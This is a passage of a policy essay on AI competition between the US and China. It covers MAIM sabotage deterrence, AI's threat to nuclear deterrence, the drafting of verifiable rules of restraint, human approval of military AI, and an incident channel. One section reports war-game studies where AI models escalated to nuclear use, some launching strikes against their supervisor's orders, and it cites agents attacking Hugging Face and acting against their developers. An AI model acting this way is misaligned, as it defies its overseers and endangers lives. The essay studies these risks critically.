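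1. Each power watches the other's data centres, chip supplies and laboratories, at first by spying and later, if the two can agree on it, by inspection.
2. Its analysts conclude that the rival has begun, or is about to begin, a project that could give it lasting dominance. An intelligence recursion is the main example.
3. It warns the rival, following an escalation ladder that it has explained in advance.
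4. If the project goes on, its agents covertly degrade the training run.
5. If that fails, it attacks the data centres openly, first through computer networks and then physically.
6. At the top of the ladder, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A rival that expects all this should not begin, so a threat that works would seldom have to be carried out. The paper also recommends building AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

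In the game, MAIM makes pushing alone less rewarding. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the lone pusher with 1 instead of 5. Pushing alone stops being attractive once the chance of successful sabotage reaches one in four, since 5 − 4 × 0.25 = 4. If the power under threat detects the project seven times in ten, dares to act six times in ten and succeeds six times in ten, the combined chance is only 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Critics have challenged each factor.

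### Seeing the line

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or might mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains why both errors are likely. Developers can't predict how good their own next model will be at a given task, and they can add abilities after training by giving it better tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to estimate, from outside, capabilities that the developers themselves don't know.

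False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose the rival has a 5 per cent chance of being near the line in a given year, and analysts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of such cases but also in 10 per cent of harmless ones. Over 1,000 such years, they would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. About two alarms in three would be false, and after each alarm the government would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state.

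Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Spies will study a rival's AI in any case, and frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but it calls for governments to use force despite that uncertainty, which makes each error more harmful. MAIM's remedy is to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is credible only if the power making it can already see the activity it threatens to punish.

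The line is also hard to place because a recursion might develop gradually, with AI writing a third of a laboratory's research code, then half, then nearly all. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor never takes a slice big enough to justify a war. MIRI also thinks that waiting for automated research before reacting leaves too little margin. David Abecassis, a critic quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, suggests that the step from recursion to superintelligence could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

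They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than they suppose, because everyone would notice if the grid went down and only the response would be uncertain. A rival might not know that automated research had crossed the line at all. MIRI instead proposes drawing the line earlier, at things a foreign power can count, such as advanced chip production or concentrations of computing power, but this would forbid much harmless AI along with the dangerous kind.

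### Whether sabotage would work

Developers measure a model's performance throughout training, so they would often notice sabotage and could return to a saved copy. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware spread over many sites and several operators would be even harder to disable. In AI war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and development slowed but did not stop.

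Sabotage that only delays the lone pusher may not deter it. If the delay left the pusher with a payoff of 4.5 instead of 1, pushing would beat the 4 from mutual restraint even if sabotage succeeded every time. Deterrence then depends on how long the delay lasts and what the other side does with it. Mazarr has deeper doubts about physical attack. Drawing on *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an earlier RAND critique he wrote with two colleagues, he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

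Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may not stop a determined rival but claim it can still slow one down. A rival that hides, disperses and armours its data centres has less money and time for research, and it shows what it intends by ignoring each warning. They add that powerful states could severely restrict the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a fair defence of a more modest MAIM, which would gain some years to arrange something better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence could slow the most advanced projects for a while but could hardly halt progress for good. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

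That warning bears on a disagreement about what governments should build. Hendrycks and Khoja want each power's most advanced projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr wants AI facilities hidden, dispersed, duplicated and defended, and wants both governments to commit formally not to attack each other's AI progress. His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, also includes close intelligence on the rival, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a general effort to make society harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making a country's AI sector resilient instead of racing as fast as possible. In the game, resilience raises the payoff of zero that a power gets when it is cheated, so the power has less to fear. But resilience also weakens the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends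 on, so a government can't fully have both.

### Whether sabotage would start a war

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual vulnerability was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side stays ready to strike first at the projects its rival values most, on ambiguous evidence. A power close to superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, because it might be able to prevent the attack once it had finished. In the earlier critique, Mazarr and his colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

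Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is pre-emption, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that states would turn to sabotage anyway, so it is better to have an escalation ladder that includes warnings. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer precedent is the Chinese bomb. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about acting together against China's nuclear programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. In September 1964 the Johnson administration decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States held back even though it was far stronger than China, which could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

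In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford doubts the parallel with nuclear deterrence. One objection he made with Oscar Delaney is that the victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who the saboteur is. But it may matter a good deal for keeping the peace, because large training runs also fail by accident, and a government that expects sabotage will be inclined to suspect it even when the cause is a faulty cooling system.

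MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what governments will be tempted to do than as an arrangement to rely on. The temptation exists if either side believes that whoever pushes ahead alone gets a payoff of 5. Explicit warnings are probably better than silence, but a threat that depends on uncertain detection, an unclear line and a reversible attack is unlikely to be enough of a penalty on its own.

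### If both had superintelligence

The game so far assigns a payoff of zero to a power that falls behind its rival. In practice, that power might still have nuclear forces that could survive an attack, which would keep its rival from dictating to it on the matters it cared about most. If both countries acquired superintelligence, each would want to know whether the other's systems could take that protection away.

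Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they explained that to escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of the victim's nuclear weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the victim launched.

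Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other signals. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines into the water. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one could face ruinous retaliation. Winter-Levy mentions that the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but it was never good enough to attempt a disarming strike.

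Mobile launchers are more exposed. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which AI is well suited to finding in satellite images. The defenders can respond cheaply with decoys, netting over roads, and faster trucks. The attacker's main difficulty is the number of launchers it must destroy. If it must destroy 100 hidden launchers and has a 99 per cent chance against each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each.

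Command systems are the least certain part. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, too deep for better targeting to help, but a skilled cyberattack might delay orders long enough for other weapons to arrive. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network without risking that it would look like a first strike. Silencing a government also wouldn't necessarily prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes that long-range missiles can run on 1950s technology, so a country doesn't have to match its rival's AI to keep a deterrent.

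Govind Pimpale takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He thinks disarming strikes have so far been too expensive to prepare, but that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, and he estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people, whereas older plans implied millions of deaths.

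Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so defence loses. If AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000, defence wins. But that would be a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious on his own evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from manufacturing and parts, though Pimpale does argue that testing and paperwork account for much of the price of parts.

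Both sides of this debate mostly describe a country with superior AI facing one without it. If both countries had superintelligence of similar quality, they could make cheap satellites and interceptors, but also cheap decoys, quieter submarines and more missiles, so the cost-exchange ratio might stay close to its current level. Mutual vulnerability would be in much greater danger while only one country had superintelligence, and the danger would increase if its lead lasted longer or grew faster. Lalwani concedes that a very fast rise in AI capability could change the calculation. Winter-Levy also leaves open that advanced AI might invent methods nobody can foresee, a possibility that matters more with superintelligence than with any weaker system.

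Fear of this capability could do harm long before it exists. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a Bulgarian presentation of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, reports that states worried about their command systems may cut steps from the process of launching a counterattack. Pimpale expects such states to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would give a frightened government another reason to hand more of the launch process to machines. The Lima statement of 2024 forbids giving machines the final decision but doesn't cover the earlier steps.

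There is a Cold War precedent for protecting the other side's ability to retaliate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, and later to one, partly because good defences would have driven both to build more missiles. Pimpale mentions a modern equivalent that would cap satellites, interceptors or the computing used for military research. He doubts that a country well ahead would sign, since only the country behind would gain.

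### Near-parity and a large lead

Published measurements put China a short time behind the United States in AI. According to Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance centre GovAI, Chinese models have consistently trailed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and general benchmarks put the gap at months. Wildeford and Delaney also estimate a gap of only months. Neither the index nor the estimate measures military power, and a country can make good use of models that aren't the best.

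A country with a lead can slow down alone for a time. For example, if two countries were advancing at the same pace and one was eight months ahead, the leader could stop completely for eight months, or go at half speed for sixteen, before the other caught up. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that democracies can slow down only within their lead over authoritarian states, and he wants that lead "as large as possible".

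Qian objects that no lead will feel large enough. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted tighter controls on China how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied "the larger, the better". She thinks Americans keep finding reasons to discount the measured lead, and her replies to three of those reasons are fairly strong.

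Talent, electricity and data all affect how China compares with the United States in AI. Several prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. The Chinese language makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so laboratories in both countries begin with much the same text, most of it Western. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages of training will take 55 per cent of the computing used by OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. Those stages need specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is young.

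These replies show that China is unlikely to overtake the United States through some hidden advantage during a short slowdown, but not that a lead of months is safe. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, a few months could decide everything, and a leader would have good reason to want a longer lead. But the same argument would apply to a two-year lead if the leader stopped short of the threshold for recursion and the follower then reached it, so a longer lead would delay the problem of trust without solving it.

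If a growing American lead makes Beijing expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, or to face an American monopoly on superintelligence, Beijing has stronger reasons for sabotage while it still has time. Washington would have less reason to sign an agreement, because it would expect to win. Under near-parity, each side could hope to win with one more effort, and neither could slow down alone for long. But both would have something to lose from a race and something to offer in a bargain, and neither could easily disarm the other. Near-parity is probably the better starting point for an agreement between the two powers, as it was in 1972. A lead is better for a slowdown that the United States makes by itself, so policies that serve one aim can damage the other.

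The two governments may also face a different game with each step they consider. Connecting AI to the decision to launch nuclear weapons offers a small gain and an enormous shared danger, so the lone pusher's figure is low and each government gives up little by holding back. Using AI to speed up drug research or ordinary military logistics offers large gains at modest risk, and no promise to forgo it would last. Fully automated AI research falls between these cases and is the most contentious, because it combines the largest possible gain with the largest possible loss of control. A government deciding where to seek restraint should estimate the figures separately for each step, and also consider how its rival would estimate them.

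Some changes would suggest that the rival now believes it is in the worse game. Its officials might start naming a year after which it will be too late to catch up, or it might build interceptors and submarine-tracking satellites on a scale that makes sense only against a major nuclear power. Moving data centres underground is harder to interpret, since a government may do it either to survive sabotage or to push ahead without fearing it. The leading country's conduct can also be a sign. If Washington set a lead at which it would be willing to slow down, reached it and then asked for a larger one, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington never intended to slow down.

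## Writing rules of restraint that can be kept

Even if both governments had reason to hold back, each would need to tell when the other had stopped. That depends largely on how the rules are worded. A usable rule specifies an actor, an act, an object, a threshold and any exceptions, and it covers something an outsider could observe.

The launch-notice agreement of 1988 does all of this in a few paragraphs. The actors were the American and Soviet governments, the act was launching, and the object was any long-range ballistic missile, based on land or in a submarine. The agreement set no minimum size and made no exception for tests. Each side had to give the date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. Both had satellites that could detect the heat of a launch, so either would have noticed an unannounced one within minutes.

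### Redrafting one sentence

According to Bessent, the presidents essentially agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Almost every part of that rule leaves a gap.

| Part | In the sentence | What the gap permits | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | None | A contractor or an intelligence agency lets its system decide | Armed forces, intelligence services and anyone acting on their orders |
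| Act | "Decisions" | Machines choose the targets, and only the final order counts as a decision | Using a weapon or a destructive cyberattack |
| Object | None | Each side exempts whatever it likes | The other power's forces, territory, satellites and networks |
| Threshold | "Major" | A hundred small strikes, none of them major | Any use that could kill or do lasting damage |
| Human role | "Involved" | An officer approves machine advice within seconds | An officer who knows the evidence and can refuse |
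| Exceptions | None | Ships' defensive guns break the rule, so both sides learn to ignore it | Defence against weapons already on their way |
| Observable sign | None | Neither side can show that it complied | Records of approvals, handed over after an incident |

Put together, the tighter wording might read as follows:

1. Neither power's armed forces or intelligence services, nor anyone acting on their orders, will use a weapon or a destructive cyberattack against the other's forces, territory, satellites or networks unless an officer has approved that use.
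2. The officer must have authority to refuse, and must know the target, the expected harm and the evidence that identifies the target.
3. One approval covers one target, or a list of targets that the officer has examined one by one, and lapses after an hour.
4. A system may fire without approval only at missiles, shells or drones already approaching the people, ship or base it defends.
5. Any use without approval, even by accident, is a breach, and the side responsible will report it at once.
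6. Each side will record every approval and hand over the relevant records within 72 hours of an incident.

The numbers are placeholders for negotiators to replace. The fourth clause would probably cause the most argument, because one navy's scout drone looks to the other like an approaching weapon. The fifth is included because an attack may be deliberate, accidental or unauthorised. Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, separates these cases in its model of how an AI crisis begins. In the same set, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, asks the two governments to define them jointly.

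Kahl also proposes a narrower rule, which may be a better place to start. In peacetime and in routine encounters, such as one side's aircraft intercepting the other's, any use of weapons would need "affirmative human authorization". Speed matters less in these encounters than in war, so each side would give up less by agreeing to the rule. The encounters are also frequent, so each side would have a record of the other's conduct before a crisis.

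Existing texts offer limited help. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023, is not binding, and China has not endorsed it. An early version included a provision that states keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final version omits it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes the declaration's most relevant provision, which is that states should train the people who use or approve military AI "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Both powers declined to join another declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's own wording there is that "relevant weapon systems"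 should always remain under human control, which lets Beijing decide which systems are relevant.

Translation is another difficulty. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams found they needed two parallel glossaries, one written by each side's experts, to understand each other's terms. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. A treaty would need a single agreed definition of "approve" in both languages.

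### Approval in seconds

Suppose that during a standoff in the South China Sea an American system identifies 40 Chinese missile launchers and warns that they will fire within four minutes. The officer on duty has six seconds to review each one. She approves the whole list, and the United States has complied with Bessent's sentence. A Chinese officer whose similar system has just detected American preparations can do the same. Both governments could start a war while truthfully saying that humans were involved.

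In his contribution to the Brookings–Tsinghua essays, Sun Chenghao of CISS distinguishes systems in which a human must approve each action, systems that a human supervises and can stop, and systems that act alone. He writes that in many systems of the first two kinds, the human's role has shrunk to formal approval with little real chance to intervene. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

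Armed forces buy these systems for their speed. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to find targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, work that had taken hours or days reportedly took minutes. Kahn and colleagues also question a well-known example of hasty approval, the early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets suggested by a system called Lavender. They think these reports were probably wrong and that the results reflected the error rates commanders were willing to accept. If so, a rule about how long an officer spends reviewing each target would not have addressed the main cause.

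Their own experiment tested how people respond to such advice. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features, usually with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Participants then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made little difference to the public.

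These results suggest that training helps. But the cadets were students answering a survey for a little course credit, the public had taken the same test three years earlier, and neither group had to approve hundreds of strikes in a night. Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This should worry anyone planning for much better AI, because an officer who has almost always seen a system be right is poorly placed to catch its rare mistakes.

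Human judgement can also fail. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it.

A minimum review time would therefore be a weak safeguard on its own, since an officer can wait out the required time without reviewing anything. A better test would be to mix false recommendations into exercises and count how many the officers reject. If an officer approves 100 recommendations out of 100, including five planted errors, the machine is making the decisions. The two governments could exchange these rejection rates without revealing any software, though either government could falsify its own.

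If both powers had superintelligence, even an hour might not be enough for an officer to review a proposed action. He could check whether a building was a barracks, but not whether a plan with 10,000 steps would end the war or widen it. A system that chose which three options to show him could settle the outcome before he saw them. A rule would therefore have to cover who draws up the options as well as who picks one.

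### AI models in simulated wars

One reason to keep humans in these decisions is how AI models behave when researchers put them in charge. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran a war game in which AI agents led eight invented countries, using five models that are now old. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, and most of them occasionally took extreme violent or nuclear actions. The same paper describes a later experiment with 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

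*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) used longer games and stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides moved at once. Each announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then chose from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

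Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concession options. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes it described as strictly limited to military targets, but its opponent saw only the all-out attack.

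The percentages are consistent with 14 games per model, so one game would shift a figure by seven points. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. He also cast the models as leaders in a contest that one side had to lose.

A much larger test gave a milder result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios on nuclear policy to eight models, varying the country being advised and some of the wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended use in under 2 per cent of answers. The difference from Payne's result suggests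 that the rate of nuclear use depends heavily on the set-up, and neither figure predicts what a model would advise in a real crisis.

The most relevant finding for an officer's work is that the advice often changed. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine.

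The language a model works in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should strike an opponent that could not retaliate, framing the question as a board game in which launching always guaranteed a win. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of 30 runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a separate test, telling the model to reason in Japanese about an English prompt cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English, so neither study shows whether one model would give American and Chinese commanders the same advice.

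None of these nuclear tests had human players for comparison, but Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The evidence shows that a single machine recommendation is a poor basis for an irreversible act, though it doesn't prove that officers would choose better. A drafter could add a clause requiring the system to answer the same question in several different wordings and show the officer any disagreement among its answers. The extra computing would take seconds.

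*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that there is no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A rule that models must not escalate would therefore be impossible to check. A rule about approvals may be easier to check because it concerns people, orders and records.

### Six rules ranked by cost

In the two-player game, a penalty worked only if its size times the chance of being caught offset the gain from cheating. A gain of 4 with a one-in-ten chance of detection would need a penalty of 40. A rule can survive poor checking only if following it means giving up little. The table lists the rules in order, starting with those that require giving up the least.

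| Rule | Cost to each side | What an outsider could observe | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use | Very low | Almost nothing | Let machines prepare everything except the last step |
| Notice of major training runs | Low | Large data centres and their power use | Split one run into several |
| No AI-enabled attack on nuclear command systems | Low in peace, higher in war | Some intrusions, seen by the victim | Call the intrusion spying |
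| No autonomous attack on civilian infrastructure | Low in peace, higher in war | The damage, but not who or what decided on it | Say that the agent escaped |
| Limits on automated AI research | High | Very little | Have a person approve the machine's work unread |
| A halt to more capable AI | Very high | Large training runs, but little small-scale research | Use hidden chips or better methods |

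The first rule is already in writing, and it lasts because breaking it would bring almost no advantage. The second would copy the 1988 agreement. Requiring notice above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. A developer could avoid giving notice by training a model to 0.9 × 10²⁶ and improving it later under another name, so the count should include all the computing spent on a model and on any model it was built from. Companies would object to revealing their schedules, and Washington might not want Beijing to have them. But giving notice would leave both sides free to build what they like, so this rule would restrict them less than any other rule on training.

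Kahl suggests the third rule as a supplement to the Lima statement. The rule would be easier to apply without the words "AI-enabled", because the victim of an intrusion can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the code. Kahl notes that outsiders can hardly distinguish a drone or satellite that runs AI software from one that doesn't, so rules about acts are more useful than rules about AI. The missile-defence treaty of 1972 is a precedent, since both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means each used to check compliance. Such a promise is harder to keep today because, as Sun describes, the same satellite links and missiles often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A navy losing a conventional war would be strongly tempted to attack a shared satellite.

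The word "autonomous" weakens the fourth rule in the same way. An attack on a power station does the same damage whether an officer or an AI agent chose the target. Washington and Beijing could instead promise not to attack each other's civilian infrastructure in peacetime and accept responsibility for agents run by their own companies. For example, a government might have six hours to stop such an agent after the other side reported it.

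Limits on automated research are the hardest to write. If a person must approve every change to a new model, laboratories will face the same problem of people having only seconds to approve each decision. A cap on the computing that AI systems may use for unsupervised experiments would be easier to check, but only someone inside the data centre could check it.

### Slowing down and stopping

The most prominent proposal for a demanding rule comes from the head of a company that would have to obey it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for developers to slow how fast they make models more capable, so that safety work can catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, stronger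 agents acting against their developers' wishes could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
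3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. That step specifies who must act, what they must do and what others can observe. Amodei proposed the other steps without figures. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for American legislation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, there are five principles, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI.

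Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The Chinese complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China and no slowdown that lets Beijing overtake, so Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. In November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. That condition probably rules out strong versions of the second and third steps.

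Other critics doubt the companies. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between calling for restraint and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages others to race. Elon Musk supported Amodei but expected research to continue, with companies withholding new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would be a poor form of restraint between rival powers, because each would fear the other's unreleased models.

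MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would go much further. It would have a coalition led by the United States and China forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower cap of 10²³ on further training of an existing model. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the first cap. The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while preserving current uses of AI that are safe. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into monitored centres. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, a group at that limit would need

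10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the cap. A hundred hidden groups working together without loss could do it in 18 days, so the cap is only as good as the count of chips.

This proposal has the most exact thresholds of any, but it would also require the most of both governments. They would give up the next generation of commercial AI along with the dangerous kind, and the country that is behind would have to accept staying behind. The caps would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would fit under the cap in a little over four years. MIRI's answer is the ban on research, which would require governments to police ideas and small experiments as well as data centers. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, so its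 draft is more useful now as a detailed plan that governments could adopt if a disaster changed their minds.

### Rules that nobody signs

Some important restraints have lasted without a treaty. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although none of the nuclear powers has ever signed a general promise not to. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that such limits tend to be absolute because enemies who can't negotiate can still settle on "no gas". Both can see where that line is, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and against whom. Sun hopes that agreed red lines for military AI would become taboos in the same way. "No machine may launch a nuclear weapon" could become a taboo, but "humans should be involved" probably couldn't, because it doesn't draw a clear line.

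An unwritten rule can also take effect quickly. In the autumn of 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced they would withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. They signed nothing and allowed no inspections, and the withdrawals began within months. But the two sides had not agreed on how to prove they had finished, and American officials later accused Russia of not finishing.

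The pause in nuclear tests that began in 1958 failed faster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, and a few weeks later France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it must have been preparing during the pause. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes.

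An informal pause in AI training could fail in all of these ways. A laboratory could prepare its next run while formally idle, a third country could go ahead, or one leader could declare the pause over without quite ending it. Small changes in official language might give the first warning. A government that had begun to abandon the rule on human decisions might describe larger and larger operations as not major, or stretch the exception for defence to cover launchers that had not yet fired. Its forces might hold exercises in which nobody rejected a recommendation. According to Frudd, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. These plans are compatible with human approval, but Beijing could fairly ask who in the command would give it.

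## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

The redrafted rule on human decisions requires each side to report any unapproved attack at once, which works only if someone on the other side is there to take the report. In September the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November Bessent said that the wider AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials were due to discuss the details in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). Neither government has published any details. The remaining choices determine whether a warning arrives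 in time and whether the other side believes it.

### An American accident in a Chinese ministry

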